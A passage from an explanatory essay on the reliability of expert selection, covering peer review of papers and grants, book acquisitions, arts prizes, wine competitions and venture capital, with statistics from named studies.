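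A journal's decision can also affect the citations used to judge it, since publication in a famous journal brings readers. Card and DellaVigna allow for this in their model, but *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* makes a simple comparison between accepted articles, which averaged 8.1 citations over three years, and all submissions, including those never published, which averaged 5.2. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* partly avoids the problem by comparing rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper there. Papers in the same journal have a similar audience, so this is better evidence that the rejections reflected a real weakness, at least in the sense that few people would cite the papers.

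An author may cite a paper for its useful method, its famous name or a mistake worth correcting. Citation counts also leave out use in industry, public policy and teaching, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge. A careful trial showing that a treatment does not work may change what doctors do without attracting many citations. Some editors are not trying to predict citations. Bloom writes that *The BMJ*, one of the three journals in the medical study, looks for potential effects on clinical practice and breadth of interest. A low correlation with citations can therefore mean that reviewers judge badly or that they are judging something other than likely citations.

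The 2014 conference offers slight evidence that the second explanation is partly right. Reviewers there also answered a question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, those answers correlated with citations at 0.16, which is weak but stronger than the correlation for the overall score. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had the strongest correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

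### Finding errors

Researchers can test reviewers' technical assessment directly by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. The researchers know the ground truth because they planted the errors.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a paper about an invented trial of a migraine drug, which contained ten major errors. The 203 emergency medicine reviewers who responded found about a third of them on average. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors and those who recommended acceptance found 17%, so missing errors affected the verdict. Two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

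For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither knowing who the authors were nor having to sign their reports changed this number. But reviewers who did not know the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection, despite finding about as many weaknesses, which shows that a recommendation depends on more than the errors a reviewer has noticed.

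In the largest of these trials, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for *The BMJ* three papers with nine major errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the errors in each paper. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, they would together find 66%. But some errors are easier to see than others. More than 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers spotted that the randomisation was biased, which means they found the other eight errors only about a quarter of the time on average. If one reviewer in ten notices an error, a panel of three will miss it 73% of the time.

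These counts may understate what reviewers can do. Someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more, and a typical submission doesn't contain so many errors. Still, reviewers do no better on errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in the trial reports.

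## Peer review of grant applications

Reviewers of a grant application can't examine the results, as a paper's referees can, because the applicants are asking for the money to produce them. Reviewers can look for flaws in the plan, such as a trial with too few patients, but they also have to guess whether the method will work, whether the team can carry it out and whether the answer will matter.

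Grant reviewers have no results to judge, so they look closely at the applicants. NeurIPS reviewers do not see authors' names, but reviewers for the NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, have for many years scored the investigator and the research environment alongside the project's significance, innovation and approach. The approach still seems to count most. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) had 605 experienced reviewers score summaries of invented NIH applications. In all four versions, the score for approach correlated most strongly with the overall score, at between 0.50 and 0.70.

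### From reviews to the funding line

An application to the NIH goes to a *study section*, one of about 200 panels of scientists. A few members, usually three, read it closely and each score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). According to Erosheva and colleagues, the panel can use these scores to set aside applications with no realistic chance of funding, and then meets to discuss the rest. The final score usually combines all the members' votes, although most members rely heavily on the assigned reviewers.

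*Does peer review choose the best science?*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of a 2015 paper by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, explains how the NIH uses the score to decide what to fund. The NIH converts the score into a *percentile*, the application's rank among those the study section reviewed that year, with 0 the best. Each NIH institute then funds applications in that order until its money runs out. The worst percentile it will normally fund is called the *payline*. In 2013 the NIH funded 14% of applications.

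Other funders use different procedures. The Austrian Science Fund gets at least two written reviews from abroad, each with a score from 0 to 100. A board then decides what to fund, and all disciplines compete for the same money. The European Union's Marie Curie Actions, which pay for researchers' training and mobility, send each proposal to three reviewers, who score it at home and then meet in Brussels to agree on a single score.

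### Disagreement at four Norwegian funders

Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from 6,014 reviewers, covering 28,573 applications between 2013 and 2024. They published their predictions and methods before analysing the data. After they removed incomplete records and applications with only one review of a given type, 89,284 reviews remained, 84% of them from the Research Council of Norway. They measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score for that application. This distance averaged 0.57 points on the scale from 1 to 7.

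They then worked out where the variation in this distance came from:

| Source | Share of the variance in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Stable tendencies of individual reviewers | 3.1% |
| The application | 24.1% |
| The funding programme | 0.5% |
| The funder | 17.0% |
| Residual | 55.2% |

The 24.1% attributed to the application reflects that some applications divided their reviewers more than others did. An ICC would instead measure how much of the variation in scores comes from differences in quality. The funder's share comes almost entirely from the Kavli Trust, which had only twelve reviewers, and falls to 0.5% without it. The residual is the part specific to one reviewer's reading of one application.

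Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that differences in reviewers' strictness cause little of the disagreement. Their stronger evidence is that disagreement fell by only about 1.5% when they standardised each reviewer's scores, which removes those differences. It would have fallen by about 10% if strictness had caused a fifth of the variance among scores for the same application. The 3.1% is weaker evidence, because even then strictness would account for only about 3% or 4% of the variance in distance from the average, since harsh and lenient reviewers both stray from it.

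The residual could reflect passing moods or lasting differences of opinion, and the Norwegian data cannot separate the two because nobody scored an application twice. Schmaling and Gallo asked 83 of their reviewers to rescore the same summaries two weeks later. For a summary without weaknesses, about 61% of the variance among reviewers' overall scores persisted, so most of that disagreement was a stable difference of opinion. For three summaries with weaknesses, the figures were 0%, 53% and 62%, but at most 30 reviewers rescored each one, too few for a firm estimate.

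Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed more than other reviewers who also read in depth, by 0.088 points, or 15% of the average. The team had predicted that these specialists would agree more. In-depth reviewers disagreed 6% less than ordinary panel members, so the specialists disagreed about 10% more than ordinary members. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a 2016 study, also found slightly larger differences between scores when reviewers had more expertise. Specialists may see more to argue about, or funders may send them the most difficult applications.

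The other effects were also small. Disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years, and single-gender groups of reviewers disagreed about 2% less than evenly mixed ones. Only four of the 15 predictions were supported.

### Single reviews and averages

Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, report an ICC of 0.26 for a single review at the Austrian Science Fund. The average of the fund's 2.8 reviews per proposal has a reliability of 0.50, which is at the low end of the 0.50 to 0.65 range for averaged reviews in Norway.

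*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reports an ICC of 0.67 for 24,897 proposals, without specifying whether it is for one reviewer or for the average of three. In the same study, two reviewers' scores on the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. Together, the correlations among all the criteria imply that two reviewers' overall scores correlated at about 0.39, and the average of three such scores would have a reliability of 0.66. The reported 0.67 is therefore almost certainly for the average, and a single review had a reliability of about 0.40.

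| Applications | Number | One review | Average | Reviews averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Dam | 1,716 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| Research Council of Norway | 21,627 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| Kavli Trust | 297 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 4.5 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 1,050 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 4.7 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| Australian Research Council, best 78% | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 | 4.2–4.3 |
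| NIH, full range | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 3 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences, full range | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Marie Curie Actions | 24,897 | about 0.40 | 0.67 | 3 |

Once the figures are comparable, the range is much narrower. A single grant review has a reliability of roughly 0.15 to 0.40, about the same as a referee's report on a paper. The Australian figures are among the lowest partly because they leave out the weakest 22% of proposals.

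Pina and colleagues call agreement among reviewers in the Marie Curie Actions high, mainly because reviewers' scores differed from the average by a median of only 5.4 points out of 100. But the final scores were close together, as at the Foundation Dam, with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 11.

The spread of scores also explains why two findings about the humanities seem to conflict. Hesselberg and colleagues found the most disagreement there and the least in mathematics and the natural sciences, whereas Mutz and colleagues found the highest ICC in the humanities. Estimates from the Austrian model fit both findings. Humanities reviewers did disagree more, as their scores for the same proposal had a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, compared with 11.6 in the natural sciences. But humanities proposals also differed more from one another, with a variance of 80.6 against 35.5,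 and this raised the ICC.

### Choosing among good applications

Erosheva and colleagues set out to explain the reliability of zero reported in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). In that study, 43 reviewers scored and criticised 25 applications. They did not agree on the scores, or on how serious weaknesses had to be to justify a given score. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome of a review depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. However, the NIH had funded all 25 applications, some immediately and others only after revision, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

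In their reply, Erosheva and colleagues showed that a single NIH rating has a reliability of 0.34 across all applications, but that the estimate drops to exactly zero when they keep fewer than the best 69%. That drop overstates the effect of range restriction on the mock review, because they picked the best applications using the same ratings from which they calculated reliability. This removes differences due to luck in the ratings as well as differences in quality, so the remaining averages are artificially close together. Pier and colleagues used new reviewers for the mock review. If the NIH had picked the top fifth using average scores with a reliability of 0.61, new ratings of those applications should have a reliability of about 0.21. The confidence interval for the mock review went up to only 0.14.

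Twenty-five applications are too few for that gap to be strong evidence. But the 412 scientists who reviewed 48 NIH applications, half of them unfunded, also showed low agreement. Range restriction probably explains much, but not all, of the difference between 0.34 and zero.

Panel discussion does not seem to solve the problem. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), Carnes and Pier report agreement in mock study sections using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. As at NeurIPS, reviewers came to agree mainly with members of their own panel.

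The Marie Curie meetings changed scores very little. The agreed scores correlated at 0.96 with the average of the three reviewers' original scores, and only 1.5% of proposals had a difference of ten points or more between the two. Pina and colleagues therefore suggest that the funder could use the average for most individual fellowships and discuss only the proposals that divide reviewers.

### Scores and later output

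The main dispute over whether grant scores predict results is between two teams who used the same data. Li and Agha followed 137,215 of the NIH's standard research project grants, funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years and the citations those papers had received by 2013. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 18.6% fewer citations.

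Reviewers could have done that just by reading the applicants' CVs, since successful scientists tend to keep being cited. So Li and Agha compared grants from the same study section and year, and adjusted for the applicant's past papers, citations, grants, degrees and institution. The worse score was still associated with 14.8% fewer citations and 7.3% fewer papers. Reviewers had apparently learned something from the applications that was not in the CVs.

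Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding by then. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better and found that scores explained less than 1% of the variance in citations (r² = 0.0078). When one grant had more citations than the median and another had fewer, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

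The two effects are about the same size, although the results sound contradictory. The average grant in Li and Agha's data drew 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a difference of 14.8% is 43 citations, or 0.075 standard deviations. An r² of 0.0078 is a correlation of 0.088, so a score one standard deviation worse goes with 0.088 standard deviations fewer citations. Effects this small are far too weak to tell which of two grants will do better, but a funder with thousands of grants could gain a lot from them. Both teams also found that scores were most informative at the very top. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, grants with a percentile of 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest, and those from 3 to 20 were hard to tell apart.

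Fang and colleagues did not adjust for the year of the grant. They point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines became stricter, which would make good scores look more predictive than they were. Range restriction would make them look less predictive, but the usual correction cannot show by how much because it assumes a straight-line relationship. In their data, each one-point worsening in percentile was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, and at that rate the average grant would have a negative number of citations before the 50th percentile.

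Neither team could use rejected applications. Li and Agha studied only funded grants because rejected projects that go ahead have less money, so if they produce little, the cause may be the lack of money rather than the idea. Papers acknowledge the grants that funded them, so nothing connects a paper to an application that failed. Erosheva and colleagues note that US agencies have also used exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act to keep unsuccessful applications private.

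The NIH funds a few applications with poor scores, but their results are weak evidence of how the rejected ones would have performed. Among grants with percentiles above 50, about 1% of Li and Agha's sample, worse scores were associated with more citations. NIH staff had made exceptions to fund these applications, presumably because they saw merit that the panel had missed.

### Lotteries near the funding line

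Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers only identify the top 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. Pier and her co-authors also recommend a lottery after reviewers have removed the weaker proposals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*. The Health Research Council of New Zealand had adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants by 2015.

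The case for a lottery is that small differences in opinion decide which applications near the cut-off are funded. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* applied a hypothetical funding cut-off to scores from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best. This is partly because the fundable scores covered less than a point. Two reviewers who gave a weak application a 3 and a 4 would both reject it, but two who gave a good one a 1 and a 2 would disagree about funding it. A lottery would at least make the role of chance explicit, and it would spare panels debates over distinctions they cannot make reliably.

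The best reply to the case for a lottery uses the same evidence on citations. Scores predict little about any one grant, but a lottery discards even that information, and does so for every grant. Suppose a funder can afford half the applications in a band that is *w* percentile points wide. If it funds them in order of score, the average winner is *w*/4 points from the top of the band. With a lottery, the average winner is *w*/2 points from the top, so the average score is *w*/4 points worse.

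A lottery among the top 20% of applications, as Fang and colleagues suggest, would worsen the average score by 5 points. At Li and Agha's average rate, this would mean about 8% fewer citations. The loss would probably be larger, because they found that scores mattered most among the best applications. Fang and colleagues' own estimate implies 48 fewer citations per grant. The lottery might also save little, since reviewers would still have to read every application to find the top fifth. But a lottery confined to a band 4 points wide around the funding line would worsen the average score in the band by only 1 point, which means losing less than 2% of citations at Li and Agha's rate. A narrow lottery is therefore much easier to defend than a wide one, at least if the funder wants citations.

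Erosheva and colleagues suggest another option, which is to judge the finalists in a separate stage, with new reviewers or direct comparisons. NIH reviewers score each application against everything the agency might receive, so they may put more effort into weeding out bad proposals than into ranking good ones. A separate stage might allow finer distinctions, and Erosheva and colleagues recommend a study to compare such systems.

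A lottery could also supply some of the evidence missing from the dispute. If a funder drew from a wide band of applications, it would fund some randomly chosen projects that it would otherwise have rejected, and could see how they turned out. Because only chance would separate the winners from the losers, comparing their later work would show how much difference the money made.

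## Editorial selection in publishing and the arts

Publishers, like research funders, pay for work before anyone can know how it will turn out. An acquiring editor reads a manuscript, or only a proposal, and decides whether to buy the rights and for how much. A prize jury picks a winner from a shortlist of good novels, films or pianists. A tasting panel at a wine competition scores dozens of wines without seeing the labels and gives medals to those that score highest. Researchers have compared such choices with sales, with a work's critical standing decades later, and with the verdict when the same judge assessed the work again.

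### What publishers can foresee

In 2022 the US government went to court to stop Penguin Random House, the country's largest book publisher, from buying its rival Simon & Schuster. Executives had to explain under oath how they choose books. *United States of America v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2022), the opinion that blocked the merger, includes much of their testimony.

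Before making an offer, an editor estimates the book's profit and loss. The most important figure is expected sales, which she bases on how comparable titles sold. She uses the estimate to help decide how large an *advance* to offer, which is a payment against future royalties that the author keeps even if the book fails. Editors sometimes offer more than the estimate justifies because they love a book or think it might win an award. If several publishers are interested, the author's agent may hold an auction.

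According to a Penguin Random House presentation, 35 in 100 books make a profit, and the top 4% of those, or one or two books in every 100, generate 60% of profitability. Madeline McIntosh, who ran the company's US business, testified that hits such as *Gone Girl* sell far better than expected and deliver most of the profit. The chief executive, Markus Dohle, said, "Success is random. Best sellers are random," as Bekiempis reported in *Vulture*.

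The court rejected the publishers' claim that they could not predict which books would sell. It called their sales estimates "reasonably reliable" and noted that books with high advances tend to sell well and that editors often agree on which books will succeed. The publishers had a motive for claiming ignorance, because the government's case concerned the market for "anticipated top-selling books", which could hardly exist if nobody could anticipate them.

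Neither observation is strong evidence of foresight. Publishers spend more on promoting the books they paid more for. The two companies spent under $10,000 on average to market a book with an advance below $250,000, and between $40,000 and $90,000 on one with a higher advance. Some of the forecasts may have come true because the publisher acted on them. Bidders in an auction also influence one another, so they don't reach agreement independently. Michael Pietsch, the head of the publisher Hachette, described "a kind of auction fever" in which editors raise their sales expectations because rivals want the book. Editors can disagree widely at first. In one auction, four publishers opened with bids between $150,000 and $400,000, and the winner paid $775,000.

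Publishers misjudge books less often than their unearned advances suggest. More than 85% of contracts with advances of at least $250,000 never earn enough royalties to cover the advance. But publishers start to profit on most books when royalties reach about 70% of the advance, and agents deliberately push for advances that royalties will not cover.

McIntosh and the court could both be right, because forecasts can be useful on average and still miss many of the most successful books. Suppose a publisher releases 1,000 titles, of which 14 make most of the profit, and places large bets on 20. If seven of the 14 are among those 20, a title with a large bet is about 50 times as likely as any other to become a major success. But 13 of the 20 do not become major successes, and half of the major successes are books on which the publisher did not bet heavily.

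### Releasing the same songs eight times

A publisher releases a book only once, so it cannot tell a bad forecast from bad luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by releasing the same songs in several separate markets at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose which songs to play, rated them from one to five stars, and could then download them.

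A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads measured each song's quality, meaning how much this audience liked it without knowing what others had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", which all started with zero downloads. These participants also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, but only in their own world.

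The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,150 people each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world listed its most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who could not see download counts. Different songs also became hits in different worlds, and a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group without counts. The random halves control for chance variation, which matters because Salganik and colleagues recorded only about 17 to 21 downloads per song in each world. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were larger in the second run. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

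The comparison between the two runs is less reliable than the comparisons within each run, because the participants changed. Women and girls made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second. A song at the top of a list may also attract listeners just because of its position.

The experiment shows why even a perfect editor would make mistakes. She must forecast a song's success before its release, so her forecast is the same for every world, and the best she can do is predict the song's average success across them. As with unreliable ratings, her forecast's correlation with success in any single world can be no higher than the square root of the correlation between worlds. If success in one world correlates at 0.5 with success in another, that limit is 0.71. A real publisher sees only one world, so it cannot measure how much luck matters, and poor sales forecasts alone do not prove poor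 judgment.

Salganik and colleagues suggest that this explains why experts so often fail to predict hits. That is a conjecture, since they did not ask experts to predict which songs would succeed. They expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it, which would further limit how accurately anyone could predict hits.

But a publisher can also change the outcome it is trying to predict. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 participants inverted popularity rankings, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs eventually recovered. A large marketing budget might do the same for a mediocre book, and the book's sales would then seem to confirm the editor's judgment.

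### Prizes and later reputation

A novel's critical standing decades later depends less on the launch campaign. In *Awards, success and aesthetic quality in the arts* (2003), the economist Victor Ginsburgh compared winners of the Booker Prize, a British award for the best novel of the year, with the other shortlisted novels from 1969 to 1981. He counted the editions of each that appeared 11 to 20 years after the prize. In eight of the 13 years, at least one losing novel had more editions than the winner. The winner had the most in three years and tied for the most in two. In *Nominees, winners, and losers* (2013), Ginsburgh and Weyers republished these data, added a similar analysis of the Oscars, and concluded that winners are often no better than the other nominees.

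This comparison is unfair to the juries because it sets one winner against the best of up to six losers, and even a jury with good judgment would often fail that test. But in the counts that Ginsburgh and Weyers print, winners had 4.1 later editions on average and the other shortlisted novels had 2.7. In 11 of the 13 years, the winner had more later editions than the losers' average.

The Oscars data have the same problem. Ginsburgh and Weyers checked how many of 15 lists of the 100 best films, mostly from the late 1990s, included each nominee for best picture. Over 66 ceremonies, the winner was on more lists than every other nominee 26 times, tied for first nine times, and trailed at least one other nominee 31 times. With five or more nominees each year, winners drawn at random would have led outright at most about 13 times, half as often as the voters' choices did.

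In 25 of the 66 years, however, they did not even nominate the film that later appeared on the most lists. For example, *Vertigo* is on all 15 lists, while *Gigi*, which won that year, is on one.

Neither analysis can show how much of the winners' advantage came from good judgment, because a prize also brings attention. A Booker winner's cover usually mentions the prize, which gives publishers a reason to keep the book in print. Testing whether juries recognise lasting quality or help to create a reputation would require winners who owed their prize partly to luck.

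### A lucky draw at the piano

At the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels, twelve finalists play, two each evening, in an order that the organisers draw at random before the competition begins. Ginsburgh and Weyers report when the finalists played and where they ranked in the 11 competitions from 1952 to 1991.

| Final rank | Played on days 1–3 | Played on days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 16 | 28 |
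| 5–8 | 27 | 17 |
| 9–12 | 23 | 21 |

Of the 66 pianists who played in the second half of the week, 42% finished in the top four, compared with 24% of those who played earlier. The order was random, so better playing is an unlikely explanation. One possible reason is that judges must enter their grades each evening and cannot change them, so a judge who holds back high marks early in the week cannot raise those grades later. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, found that a random running order also influenced expert judges at New Wave, a pop song contest.

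Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used this accident to test whether the ranking affected careers. Highly ranked pianists go on to more success, possibly just because they play better. But late performers ranked higher without being better pianists on average. If they also had more successful careers, the ranking itself must have helped, unless playing late had some other advantage, such as more concert agents in the hall.

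Playing late raised the chance of a top-four place by 18 percentage points. Suppose, to illustrate the calculation, that it also raised the chance of a recording contract by 6 points, and did so only through the ranking. A top-four place would then raise the chance of a contract by 6/18, or about 33 percentage points. The actual analysis used measures of later success, and *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), an earlier report on the same data, concludes that high scores have an impact on later success. So when a jury cites its winners' careers as proof of its judgment, some of that success is due to the jury's own influence.

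### Tasting the same wine again

Wine competitions can test judges without the influence of popularity or reputation, because an organiser can serve a judge the same wine twice without saying so. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) reports such a test, which the winemaker Robert Hodgson ran from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a series of 30 wines, three of them poured from the same bottle. Hodgson tested 65 to 70 judges a year.

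Only about 10% of the judges consistently placed the identical wines within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which resembles the finding that conference reviewers identify poor papers better than good ones. Some of the inconsistency may come from tiredness or the taste of the previous glass, but the medals would still be unreliable even if the judges were not at fault.

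Hodgson's *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009) compared results across competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medallists received no award in at least one other competition. Hodgson concluded that winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another.

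Many wines can win gold by chance if producers enter them in enough competitions. If every competition gave golds to a random 10% of its entries, a wine entered in five would have a 41% chance of winning at least one. Some of the disagreement may arise because the entries span a narrow range of quality, since producers have little reason to pay to enter wines they consider bad. The results therefore don't show that experts cannot tell good wine from bad, but a buyer choosing between two decent bottles learns little from the medal.

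### Experts and crowds

If expert juries are this unreliable, a large audience might judge as well as they do. Many classical music competitions let the audience vote for its favourite finalist while the jury deliberates. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law (2023) studied 370 such contests in *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?* and found that the audience and the jury chose the same winner 38% of the time. With 5.4 finalists on average, random choices would have matched a little under 20% of the time, so kappa is a little over 0.2. In another 28% of contests, the jury placed the audience's favourite second.

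Audiences may have predicted later wins better than juries did. Among finalists who reached the final of a later competition, those who had won an audience prize were 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points more likely to win the later competition than those who had not. The jury's first prize did not predict later wins. Asmat and colleagues also found that women and musicians from the host country were less likely than others to win first prize, but about as likely to win the audience prize. They suggest that juries may be biased, or that a few forceful members can sway a small group.

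The estimate for the audience prize was only marginally significant, and selection may have affected the comparison. Winning a major competition reduces the need to enter another, so the first-prize winners who enter again may be those whose careers did not take off. Asmat and colleagues found no significant evidence that first-prize winners reached fewer later finals, but they had no data on who entered. The audiences also included concert organisers, agents and devoted amateurs, so they were probably not typical of ordinary listeners.

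For *Wisdom or Madness?* (2016), Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda asked a panel of experts to evaluate theatre projects that had sought money on a crowdfunding website, then compared the experts' judgments with the crowd's. The two groups agreed to a significant extent. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down. Those projects turned out no differently from the ones that both groups favoured.

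This suggests that the experts would have rejected some projects as good as those they chose. The evidence is weaker for projects that the experts liked and the crowd did not fund, because many of them could not go ahead without the money. The crowd may also have an advantage in theatre that it would lack elsewhere, since people who fund a play often want to see it.

### Should anyone score editors on sales?

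Sales are a fair test of an editor's sales forecasts, but a book that sold badly was not always an error of judgment. Editors could say that they choose books for their merit, which sales don't measure, and their willingness to pay extra for a book they love supports this. They also forecast the sales of every book before they make an offer, and sales can put them off a writer. Liate Stehlik, the publisher of William Morrow, testified that she made only a limited effort to acquire Dean Koontz's fiction because his sales were declining (Fortune, 2022).

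An editor who appeals to merit still has to say what would show that she was wrong. One possible test is a book's critical standing. In the 1960s Simon & Schuster rejected John Kennedy Toole's *A Confederacy of Dunces* with the comment that "it isn't really about anything", and the novel won a Pulitzer Prize in 1981. By that test the rejection was a mistake, regardless of the book's sales. But famous mistakes are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the manuscripts that editors were right to reject.

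A better test would follow all the manuscripts that an editor rejected and another publisher released, as researchers have done with papers that medical journals turned down. It would compare the reviews and reprints of those books with those of the books she bought, allowing for differences in marketing. Editors could also record how good they think each manuscript is, separately from how many copies they expect it to sell. If, among books with similar sales and marketing, the ones an editor admired most were still in print more often 20 years later, she would have recognised something that sales do not measure.

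A publisher could start now, without waiting 20 years, by measuring its editors' test-retest reliability. It would give editors manuscripts they had already judged, with new titles and no author's name, and exclude any they recognised. If an editor reversed many of her verdicts, the market could not explain it, because the test would not use sales figures.

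## Venture investing

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors and buys shares in young companies that might grow very quickly. It earns its return at the *exit*, when another company buys the startup or the startup sells shares to the public. Hardly anyone disputes what counts as success, because venture capitalists invest to make money, whereas editors can say they chose an unprofitable book for its merit. But the outcome takes years, most of the profit comes from a few companies, and the investment can help cause the success the investor predicted.

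### From pitch to exit

Lyonnet and Stern (2025) report that the average venture firm considers 200 ventures and invests in four. They take these figures from *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions* (Gompers and colleagues, 2020), a survey of almost 900 investors.

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, followed the whole selection process at one small Chicago firm that backs very young companies in the American Midwest. Between 2015 and 2021 the firm considered 8,815 deals. It studied 366 of them in depth, scored each on team, market, product and prospects for further funding or a sale, and then invested in 114.

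Most venture firms fund a company in stages, using each stage as a test and stopping if the results are bad. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, explain why with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so it isn't worth funding. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. A project that passes is worth $890 more than it costs on average, so a 10% chance of finding one makes the test worth up to $89. An investor can therefore make money without recognising winners at the first meeting, as long as she learns quickly which companies to stop funding.

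A startup typically takes eight to 12 years to reach an exit or a very large round of funding, according to *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models predict startup success. Most startups never reach either. Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% of American startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and these produced about half of the gross returns. The venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and its stake was worth over $4 billion by the time the firm sold it in 2005. A partner at another firm, Bessemer, reportedly avoided meeting Google's founders when they were working in his friend's garage.

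### Scores from the investors themselves

Partners at a successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade scored each venture when they first invested. Kerr and colleagues found that these scores correlated with the return multiple at only 0.1, and that ventures that did extremely well had started with much the same scores as those that failed. In a group of angel investors, who invest their own money, interest in the funded deals correlated with later success at less than 0.1.

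Both figures cover only funded ventures, so range restriction lowers them. If a firm funds the 2% of ventures with the highest scores, a correlation of 0.1 among those ventures corresponds to about 0.29 among all the ventures it considered. This estimate is only illustrative, because firms probably don't choose on scores alone and returns probably don't rise linearly with scores.

Jang and Kaplan had better data, because they could trace the companies that the Chicago firm rejected. They used a database of funding deals to see what had become of each company by March 2024. These are their results for the Midwest:

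| Outcome | Not scored | Scored but not funded | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Raised at least $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Failed | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The companies selected at each stage did better than those rejected, although the differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant for raising $50 million or for failure. The firm invested only $110,000 on average and gave little operational advice, so its money and help probably explain little of the pattern, but its approval may have encouraged other investors.

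Money raised is also only a proxy for success. It shows that other investors liked the company too, so a bias shared by the whole profession would look like foresight. Jang and Kaplan checked the proxy against the firm's returns up to December 2022. Of the 26 investments that had raised at least $10 million, 13 were worth more than three times what the firm had paid, compared with six of the 63 that had raised less. But the proxy counts the investment with the highest multiple in the firm's portfolio as a disappointment, because the company raised less than $1 million before selling for almost 70 times the firm's investment. Without that investment, the average multiple among the 63 would fall from 2.5 to about 1.4.

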